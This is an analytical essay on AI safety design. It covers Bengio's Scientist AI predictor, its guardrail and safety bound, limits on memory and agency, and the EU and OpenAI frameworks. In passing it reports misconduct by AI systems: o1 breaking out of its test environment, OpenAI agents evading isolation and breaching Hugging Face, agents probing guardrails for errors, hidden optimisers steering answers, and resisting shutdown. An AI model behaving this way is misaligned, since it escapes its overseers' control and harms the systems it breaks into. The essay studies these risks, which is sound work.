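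Bengio's team set out what the rewriting must achieve but don't provide a finished method. Plain statements will also be scarce outside science and mathematics, so the predictor might learn to treat "X is true" as another way of saying "people say X". The team answers that one fact can explain what many people say in many settings, so a network can represent it efficiently. That seems right for the shape of the Earth but is less convincing for a popular myth, because the myth explains what people say roughly as compactly as the truth would.

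After the talk published as *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025), Bengio was asked which part of the programme was likely to be hardest. He answered that the meaning of the unobserved statements might drift. He had arguments that this wouldn't happen but couldn't completely rule it out. Developers could look for drift by rewording or translating a statement and checking that its probability stays the same.

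### The posterior as the right answer

Training needs a standard for these probabilities, and the standard is a Bayesian posterior. It starts from a prior *P*₀, which gives a probability to every causal model the system can express, with more probability for simpler ones. (A causal model is a program that describes how each thing in the world depends on others.) The data *D*ₙ then make some models more likely and others less:

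*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ).

The training objective *J* is zero for a predictor that gives exactly these probabilities and positive for any other. "Honest" here means only that the predictor reports the posterior whatever effect the report will have. An honest predictor can still be wrong if the data are poor. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that if two theories fit the data equally well, the predictor averages over them and has no drive to run an experiment that would decide between them.

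Nobody can compute this posterior exactly, so the accuracy claims concern what happens as data and computing power grow. Bengio's team prove that the share of questions on which the predictor is confident without good reason shrinks toward zero. The proof assumes that the predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people will ask, an assumption almost as strong as the result itself.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that language models break Bayes' rule when they answer without reasoning, but that modern reasoning models compute exact posteriors when the problem determines the right answer, and remain consistent over more than ten pieces of data. This is encouraging evidence that networks can do the arithmetic of Bayesian reasoning, but the Scientist AI would have to weigh every explanation of everything in its data, and there is no set of correct answers to check that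 against.

### Training that ignores consequences

The design's central rule, consequence invariance, is that the training objective, the weight updates and the choice of which version to keep must not depend on the real or expected effects of using the predictor's answers. This excludes reinforcement learning on outcomes. It also excludes choosing between versions by their accuracy after release, the kind of selection that produced false forecasts in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. The predictor can still learn about consequences. For example, training may penalise it for misjudging how likely a bank run is, but must not penalise it for causing one.

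Bengio's team also define consequence invariance mathematically. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers respect every swap of future events that were equally likely beforehand, where the swap leaves the past unchanged. In their example, a counter starts at 0 and moves one step left or right at a time. Forecasts influence the counter, so any probability between 0.25 and 0.75 that the predictor gives for a move right turns out to be correct. A predictor that respects the swap of left and right must give "right" at position −3 the same probability as "left" at position 3.

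| Predictor | Forecast of "right" at −3 | Forecast of "right" at 3 | Respects the swap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't steer | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Steers towards 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | No |
| Steers towards 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Yes |

The definition therefore rules out steering towards 5 but allows steering towards 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio's team point out this gap and add that the strength of the protection depends on how many such swaps exist and can be put into words. They do not analyse that number.

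A network with random weights would almost never respect every swap, so the design imposes the condition on the training process rather than on the trained predictor. Training must not favour 5 over −5, but it could still produce a predictor that steers towards one of them, just as a fair coin still lands on one side.

The mirror swap alone would also permit a reward for making events predictable. In the counter example, a forecast of 0.75 or 0.25 has an expected squared error of 0.19, while a forecast of 0.5 has an error of 0.25. A score based on this error would favour pushing the counter in either direction equally. The rule as stated in words forbids such a score. Bengio's team leave the exact relationship between that rule and the mathematical definition to later work.

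The introduction to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* on LawZero's website says the predictor "has no stake" in the outcomes of its predictions, while the version dated 14 July 2026 says it "is given no stake". The July wording is more accurate because the rule controls only what training rewards, and a network might acquire a preference that training didn't reward.

### Forecasts as interventions

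The bank in the previous section had two accurate forecasts of failure, 0.10 and 0.95. The Scientist AI would ask the predictor separately how likely failure is if the system publishes 0.10 and how likely it is if the system publishes 0.95. Each question has the form *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(*Q̃* = *q*)), where *Q̃* is the published forecast and "do" means that something outside the model sets its value to *q*.

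The "do" matters because a published forecast can also be evidence. People who hear that a good forecaster has published 0.95 will infer that the bank was already in trouble, but if they know an experimenter picked the number, they learn nothing about the bank's past and have to consider only how depositors will react. Training is meant to teach the predictor to treat its own forecasts as if an experimenter had picked them, partly by including small artificial cases in which a forecast changes the outcome.

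Each of these questions has a single answer, so the choice between fixed points is left to the scaffold. It uses written criteria that people can audit, such as preferring the accurate forecast with the lower predicted harm. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) addresses the problem of multiple fixed points and also leaves the choice to the scaffold. A system that publishes 0.10 still influences depositors, but anyone can read the rule it followed. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest instead publishing the forecast that commits least about the future. They also describe getting accurate answers to these what-if questions as an open problem.

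Outcomes observed after release can become training data for a later run. The safety argument covers only one run on fixed data, so it doesn't show how the forecasts for such a bank would change over many runs.

### The guardrail

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold checks it against a harmful event *H* that people have specified, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. The predictor estimates the probability *p* of *H* if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. The scaffold withholds the answer if the log-odds of *H*, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), are higher with release than without it by a set limit α or more.

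A limit on the rise in log-odds can block a small increase in risk and allow a much larger one. With α at 0.5, the scaffold would block an answer that raised the chance of harm from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, because the log-odds rise by 0.69. It would release one that raised the chance from 20 to 25 percent, a rise of only 0.29, although that answer adds 50 times as much risk. People setting the limit would have to consider how likely the harm already is.

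Small risks can also add up. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.05 and these increases added together, the chance of harm would go from 0.1 percent to about 13 percent without any single answer reaching the limit. Bengio's team therefore assume separately that the whole series of releases stays below a second limit, *A*_safe, under the true posterior, which they say developers must check for each deployment. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option, which may be false in an emergency ward.

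In the safety analysis, the same predictor supplies both the answer and the estimate of how harmful that answer is. A predictor that underestimates harm would approve its own dangerous answers, so the guardrail can't protect against this fault. The rest of the argument is about how likely the fault is.

### What statelessness contributes

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* defines the predictor as stateless between queries. Bengio's team call this requirement "a further mitigation" against strategies that need state to persist across queries, but their proof of the safety bound does not rely on it to stop a plan.

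Requiring the predictor to be stateless simplifies the mathematics. Such a predictor is in effect a fixed list of answers, one for each query, so it makes sense to ask what fraction of all such lists is dangerous.

The scaffold may include a history of past queries in the context it gives the guardrail, in which case the predictor and scaffold together have state. There is good reason to include the history, because a chatbot's guardrail could hardly recognise gradual manipulation from one message. But the history would also give a predictor with a hidden goal much of the information it would otherwise lack for coordinating its answers.

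### The bound on dangerous predictors

Call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than *A*_safe, as judged by the true posterior. Training starts from random weights and involves further chance along the way, so it could produce many different predictors. Bengio's team sort these into narrow bands, where the predictors in each band have nearly the same loss, meaning the same value of *J*. The bound uses two numbers:

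- *R*_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band when the weights are random.
- *C*_bad is a limit on how many times training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band.

The theorem states that, at every step of training,

Pr(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

Suppose that in every band, at most one random predictor in a billion is dangerous. If training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the fraction by a billion, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out.

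Within each band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most *C*_bad times what it was before, and so at most *C*_bad × *R*_shell. Because this limit holds in every band, it also holds for the average over bands. The arithmetic is correct, so the strength of the guarantee depends on the size of *C*_bad and *R*_shell. Bengio's team have measured neither, and they acknowledge that neither is directly computable in practice.

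*R*_shell is especially hard to estimate for a capable predictor, because the relevant band contains networks with random weights that happen to predict as well as a fully trained one, and nobody will ever draw such a network by chance. Bengio's team suggest borrowing sampling methods from statistical physics. They also propose training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that *R*_shell is small, but even a search of 3,000 independently trained predictors that found no dangerous ones would show only that the rate was probably below one in 1,000.

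A simpler result doesn't require *C*_bad to be small. If the predictor converges to the posterior during training, and the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, then the system becomes safe in the limit. This supports the statement in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. But developers always stop training at some finite point, and they can't determine from this result whether they have trained the system enough to make it safe.

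### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

In his 2025 talk, Bengio illustrated the rarity argument with the board game Go. Suppose only one move in a hundred is good enough and a win takes about 100 moves. A player who moves at random then wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. He argued that a similarly tiny fraction of all possible predictors are able to pursue a difficult goal against human resistance.

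The 2026 paper applies this to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 users, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If one predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the fraction of predictors making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio's team call the numbers illustrative and say that the theorem does not assume independence.

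They also give a geometric version, which represents a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension per question. For example, a harmful plan might require the errors on 40 of 10,000 questions to make up at least 5 percent of the arrow's squared length. If the arrow points in a random direction, those 40 errors make up 0.4 percent on average, and under the team's formula the chance that they reach 5 percent is below 10⁻¹⁷⁶.

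These figures are less reassuring than they look, because useful networks are also extremely rare among random ones. Almost no random set of weights would play chess at grandmaster level, yet Ruoss and colleagues trained a network that does. Training finds rare networks when lowering the loss leads to them. The stronger part of the argument is therefore that lowering the loss does not lead to coordinated mistakes about harm. Because those mistakes depart from the posterior, training should generally move the network away from them.

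### Errors with a common cause

If a harmful plan needs 40 independent mistakes, each with probability 0.1, the chance of all 40 is 10⁻⁴⁰. But if one predictor in a million has learned a feature that causes all 40 together, the chance is about 10⁻⁶, which is 10³⁴ times higher.

In the chatbot example, such a feature could be a shortcut that judges each message mainly by its immediate effect. A predictor might learn this shortcut because it works well on most questions and needs little computation, but it would then miss the gradual harm in all 10,000 messages. A learned optimiser inside the network would be another shared cause of errors, since it could work out which answers served its plan.

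Part of the team's reply is to require that questions about harm have a substantial weight in training, so that a predictor that was wrong about harm everywhere would have a higher loss and fall into a different band. Suppose these questions carry 1 percent of the weight, and the predictor answers 0.01 where the posterior is 0.5. With a logarithmic penalty, each such answer has an expected penalty about 1.6 higher than the right answer. Getting every question about harm wrong in this way would raise the average penalty by 0.016, but getting one in 10,000 of them wrong would raise it by only 0.0000016.

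The loss is therefore a good way to detect widespread errors but a poor way to detect localised ones. Bengio's team accept that localised errors can remain within a band, but argue that very few arrangements of these errors would all support the same plan. This argument is persuasive if the errors occur independently, but it gives little reassurance if a feature or an internal search places them where they support the plan.

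The team's other reply concerns accidental correlation. Training responds to properties such as the size and direction of the changes that would lower the loss. Without a reward for consequences, these properties do not directly distinguish dangerous predictors from safe ones, so training could concentrate on dangerous predictors only if the properties happened to correlate with danger. The team suggest checking whether the properties predict danger among predictors with similar losses.

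Training favours shortcuts that save computation, so such a shortcut could plausibly cause this correlation. The detailed version of the bound allows for this, because it counts the "effective number of independent" errors that a plan needs, and a common cause would reduce that number from 40 to near 1. Bengio's team also acknowledge that their estimate of rarity can fail if the harmful errors lie in directions where many networks have nearly the same loss. The theorem still holds, but *R*_shell or *C*_bad may be far larger than the examples suggest.

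### Hidden knowledge, several predictors and agents

A predictor might contain information that its answers leave out. Researchers call the problem of extracting it eliciting latent knowledge. The Explainer partly solves this problem because it must state reasons in ordinary language, and the predictor must assign a probability to each one. Reasons that do not support the conclusion raise the loss. Bengio conceded in his talk that the system might contain an answer and still respond "unknown", but he thought this was good enough for safety because a guardrail should block an action whenever its answer is uncertain.

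That works if the predictor is honest when it is confident. Bengio's team recognise that an optimiser hidden in the weights could still produce sensible explanations nearly everywhere while steering a few critical answers. Some of what it represents might be impossible to put into words, so the Explainer would never reveal it. For this case, the team rely on the claim that such predictors are rare.

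The guarantee also covers only a single predictor. Whether it still holds when several interact is a question the team leave to future work.

Agents built on top of the predictor raise a harder problem, which the team also leave open. The safety argument doesn't cover unintentional, uncoordinated mistakes, but an agent can search for them. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, with each error independent of the others. An agent that submits 1,000 harmful plans has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one through. This can happen even if the predictor has no goal, because the agent supplies the coordination. Bengio said in the talk that designers would have to make sure agents don't exploit the guardrail this way.

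Independent checks would lower the chance that a harmful plan gets through. *AI Safety* (2026) presents the Scientist AI as one component of a larger system, which supplements its assessments with varied and partly independent controls. If a second check also missed one harmful plan in 1,000, and its misses were independent of the first check's, the agent would have about a 0.1 percent chance of getting a harmful plan past both in 1,000 attempts.

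### Testing the design

The 2026 paper makes a theoretical case and includes no experiments on a trained Scientist AI. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* describes the system as still under construction and reports that Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. Fornasiere and colleagues say LawZero is testing the components as it builds them.

The full design starts from random weights, so LawZero couldn't build it by converting an existing language model. But Bengio's team suggest training one further on contextualized data with the Scientist AI's objective, then comparing its safety and accuracy with those of ordinary models. This experiment could show whether contextualized data reduce imitation and whether the predictor distinguishes "X" from "someone claimed X". It would not measure *R*_shell or *C*_bad for the full design, because the network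 would start with what it had already learned from human text.

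## Memory and agency as design rules

Developers and regulators may have good reasons to limit an AI system's memory and autonomy even if neither limit proves the system safe. The defender of stateless systems in the 2023 forum exchange argued largely on engineering grounds, saying that the largest internet companies build their services from many small stateless programs because accumulated state makes even hand-written software unreliable.

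### Testing a service that doesn't change

Suppose a tester has 1,000 typical questions for a customer-service system. If the system is stateless, 1,000 tests cover them, or several thousand if the answers vary at random. If earlier questions can change later answers, the tester has to consider sequences of questions, and there are a billion sequences of three. A fault that appears in only one of them will probably reach customers. An engineer who saved only the last question may then be unable to reproduce it.

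If one copy of a stateless system fails during a job, the company can send the next request to another copy.

The defender gave self-driving cars as an example of careful development. Developers record the situations that cars encounter on the road and build a simulation that covers them. They check the simulation by running it in parallel with prototype cars, then test the finished software in real ones. The software must not learn during use, because each change would create an untested system. The defender said that every self-driving system then on sale followed this rule.

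This case is strongest for systems with narrow inputs. A language model's input can be a conversation of 100,000 tokens, and if the software sends the whole conversation each time, a series of three questions becomes one long input, so the tester again faces a billion cases. Statelessness still helps an engineer reproduce a fault, because the saved input contains all the history that could have caused it, but it no longer helps much in finding faults before release. A capable model might also recognise from the input alone that someone is testing it, and behave better than usual.

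### The 75 percent concession and later products

The critic mostly accepted the engineering case and reported being 75 percent, but not 95 percent, persuaded that production systems would keep avoiding accumulated state. One reason for accepting it was that Microsoft had limited the length of Bing's conversations in response to its early troubles.

The critic's main doubt concerned personal assistants, because people would like an assistant that remembers them. Designers of art and entertainment systems might also care less about reliability. The defender answered that an assistant could remember people without learning during use. The software would add a human-readable log of earlier conversations to the model's input and leave the weights unchanged.

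The critic and the defender were both partly right. In April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT access to users' past conversations, and Google and Anthropic introduced similar features for Gemini and Claude the same year. Coding agents commonly keep notes in files between sessions. The critic was therefore wrong to concede that companies had avoided memory across sessions. But these features work roughly as the defender proposed, by storing text and putting some of it into the context. Companies still generally change the weights by releasing a new version, which they can test first.

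Stored text still makes an assistant somewhat harder to test. After six months, an assistant with a million users has a million different sets of notes, and its developer has tested it with almost none of them. A developer can reduce the problem by testing with long, realistic sets of notes and by letting users read and delete their own notes.

### Why useful systems tend to become agents

Memory returned to AI systems because people find it useful, and the usefulness of agency also works against limiting it. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tool AIs commercially and in intelligence.

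The commercial argument is that a person who approves every step becomes the slowest part of the process. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and each step takes a model 10 seconds to do and a person 30 seconds to approve. The task takes 4,000 seconds with approval and 1,000 without, or four times as long. If a later model needs only one second per step, the task takes 3,100 seconds with approval and 100 without, or 31 times as long. As its models get faster, a company gains more by removing the person.

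The person may also stop being a useful check, since someone who can't judge a system's proposals adds delay without much safety. Gwern describes chess played by teams of people and programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people mainly picked from the program's suggestions. By around 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse.

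Gwern points out that an agent can always restrict itself to answering questions, so the best possible agent is at least as intelligent as the best possible tool. An agent can also choose what to learn from. Suppose a drug becomes harmful at some dose between 1 and 1,000 units. A learner that picks which dose to test next can halve the range each time and find the limit in about 10 tests, while one that receives results for doses in random order will typically need several hundred.

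The comparison between the best possible systems is correct but narrow. As Gwern notes, it holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. It also measures only success at the task and leaves out damage to anything else. The drug example requires very little agency, since a few lines of ordinary code can halve a range. A commenter on Gwern's argument similarly objected that a system that picks its own training examples is still very far from full autonomy.

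Another reply is that tools and agents will specialise. On this view, training on fixed data supplies most of the intelligence, and developers add a comparatively small agent on top. This described the chatbots of early 2023 well, but it may be less accurate now that developers plan very large reinforcement learning runs. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was on hold in August 2026.

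### Long tasks and goal-directed behaviour

A forum essay treats the ability to complete long tasks as more or less the same as having goals. Building a factory, for example, involves late deliveries, missing parts and refused permits. A system that switched to a new aim at each obstacle would never finish, so one that finishes must keep returning to the same target. The essay describes this as wanting something "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about what happens inside the system. It adds that the target may differ from the one the developers trained for, and that a system skilled at overcoming obstacles could treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

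The connection between finishing long tasks and steering towards a target is close to true by definition, as the essay says. But the connection applies to the whole running system, and the target may be a line of text in the scaffold. If an operator deletes the instruction to finish the factory by June, a model that was only following that instruction will stop. The claim that the system's target will differ from the developers' target needs separate evidence, and the essay says it offers even less argument for this.

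One reader tried to turn the dispute into a bet, giving a 70 percent chance that by December 2025 AI systems could write novels that judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. If they could, the reader gave an 85 percent chance that a system about as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it. Another reader objected that most of their disagreement was about whether a system was tool-like, which nobody knew how to measure.

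*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This is good evidence that a model can overcome obstacles nobody expected it to, but weaker evidence that the model had a goal of its own, since it was still working on the task the testers had set.

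### Dividing agency among components

A developer who accepts that useful systems need agency can still choose how to divide it among people and software. Another forum essay lists four features of an agent: goals, the ability to act, an understanding of the situation and the ability to plan. People often divide these among themselves. For example, a management consultant studies a firm's situation and plans how to meet its goals, then leaves the firm to carry out the plan. In an AI system for booking travel, the traveller could state the goal, a model could propose flights, ordinary code could reject anything over budget, and the traveller could pay.

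With this arrangement, people can read the goal in the scaffold, check the limits in the code and test the planner without letting it act. The guardrail around the Scientist AI relies on a similar division. The forum post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* predicts that tools will be key components of agents that people can at least debug. It also warns that anyone who knows how to build a well-aligned agent could probably use the same methods to build a misaligned one.

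Dividing a system into components doesn't guarantee that each one is free of goals. A planner that can handle almost any goal might acquire one of its own in training and favour plans that serve it, as consultants sometimes recommend plans that create more work for consultants. The essay on the four features mentions this risk. It also points out that moving information between components takes time, because the planner has to receive everything relevant about the situation. A company that wants a faster system therefore has a reason to merge them.

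Developers can also leave a system autonomous but restrict what it can do. A forum commenter who works in high-frequency trading described the industry's programs as some of the most autonomous in use, but very constrained in their actions. A trading program that can only buy and sell cannot copy itself to another server, but it can still do great financial harm. Gwern cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that suffered heavy losses from its own software, as an example of how hard it is for people to find a fault before losses mount.

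### Safety gained and capability lost

The engineering case and the argument from usefulness apply differently to different restrictions. There is no common measure of each restriction's drawbacks, so the comparison below is a judgement based on how the systems work.

| What the developer removes | Main safety gain | What can still go wrong | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory between sessions | A goal or false belief from one session doesn't carry over in the system's own records | Goals in the weights, and traces on the web or in users' files | Long projects and personal assistants work less well |
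| Weight updates during use | The model stays the one the developer tested | Faults that testing missed | The model learns lasting skills only with a new release |
| Tool access | The system can't directly run code, send messages or spend money | People may act on bad or manipulative answers | A person has to carry out every step |
| Training by reward | Training doesn't favour outputs for their effects | Goals from imitation or learned search | Probably much weaker performance on long tasks |

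Removing weight updates is the best trade-off of the four. It keeps safety tests relevant until the next release, and little is lost because a developer can put new facts into the context. Whether to remove stored memory depends on the job. A system that checks single transactions for fraud may not need notes from earlier sessions, but a coding agent on a large project does.

Removing tools gives the largest immediate reduction in harm, because it works whether or not the model has a goal, but it also removes much of what customers pay for. Removing training by reward has the most uncertain tradeoff. It may prevent goals that would be very hard to detect later, and it may improve prediction, since Li and colleagues found that assistants predict text worse than the models they were trained from. But developers have used reward to teach models to complete tasks, and nobody has yet shown that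 a predictor and a scaffold can fully replace it.

Companies are likely to compare these losses with the cost of monitoring an unrestricted agent. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. A company will probably prefer using a fifth more computing power to taking away its agents' tools. Whether that is a good choice depends on how much the monitoring misses, which the overhead figure doesn't measure.

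### Autonomy, planning and memory in the EU's code

The European Commission released a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists possible sources of large-scale risk that developers should consider, several of which closely match the criteria of agency.

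| Property | Wording in the code |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | "capabilities to operate autonomously" |
| Long-term planning | "capabilities of long-horizon planning, forecasting, or strategising" |
| Goals | "'goal-pursuing', harmful resistance to goal modification, or 'power-seeking'" |
| Learning | "capabilities to adaptively learn new tasks" |
| Tools | "access to tools (including other AI models/systems)" |
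| Memory between sessions | No entry |

The code also names loss of control as one of four risks that developers must always assess. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This definition doesn't require the model to have memory.

Leaving memory off the list is reasonable, since memory alone is weak evidence of danger and the list is explicitly not exhaustive. The code's testing rules can still cover memory, because they require developers to test a model under conditions that match its expected use, including "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access". If a product will give a model months of stored notes, a test without notes arguably fails this requirement. Stating this explicitly would make the code clearer.

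GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, comes closer to naming memory. Its risk framework for AI agents lists learning from experience and forming plans among an agent's "cognitive" capabilities.

### OpenAI's safety frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) sets out how the company handles capabilities that could cause severe harm. It concentrates on three "Tracked Categories", one of which is biological and chemical capabilities. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* puts "Long-range Autonomy" in a lower tier called "Research Categories", for risks that don't yet meet the criteria for tracking. Autonomous replication, a system's ability to copy itself and keep running without help, is in the same tier.

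The blogger Zvi strongly disliked this change in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI considered these risks not mature enough, but Zvi replied that autonomy was advancing fast and that a new benchmark showed models getting close to autonomous replication. In July 2026, the OpenAI agents that got around their isolation from one another also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test, which seems to support Zvi's view.

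OpenAI's response focused on limiting what its models could access and on monitoring them. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the company paused some work with models that could run code or access the internet, then added isolation and continuous security testing. It now requires stricter monitoring for advanced models that can use external tools. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. An agent that takes one step every 10 seconds could take 180 steps in that time, so late alerts would do little to stop a fast attack unless the isolation also held.

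OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework by August 2026, so how the framework treats autonomy may change. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* already has a heading for loss of control. In September, OpenAI wrote that nobody should pursue "fully autonomous" self-improvement of AI "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes isolated environments during research, then alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model internally.

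OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published later that month, proposes limits on how capable superintelligent systems become relative to people. These limits would restrict intelligence, one of the three pillars of agency that Bengio and colleagues describe. The controls on tools restrict the second pillar, affordances. For the third, goal-directedness, OpenAI relies on shaping and monitoring its models' behaviour. It has paused some training by reward but has not given up the method.
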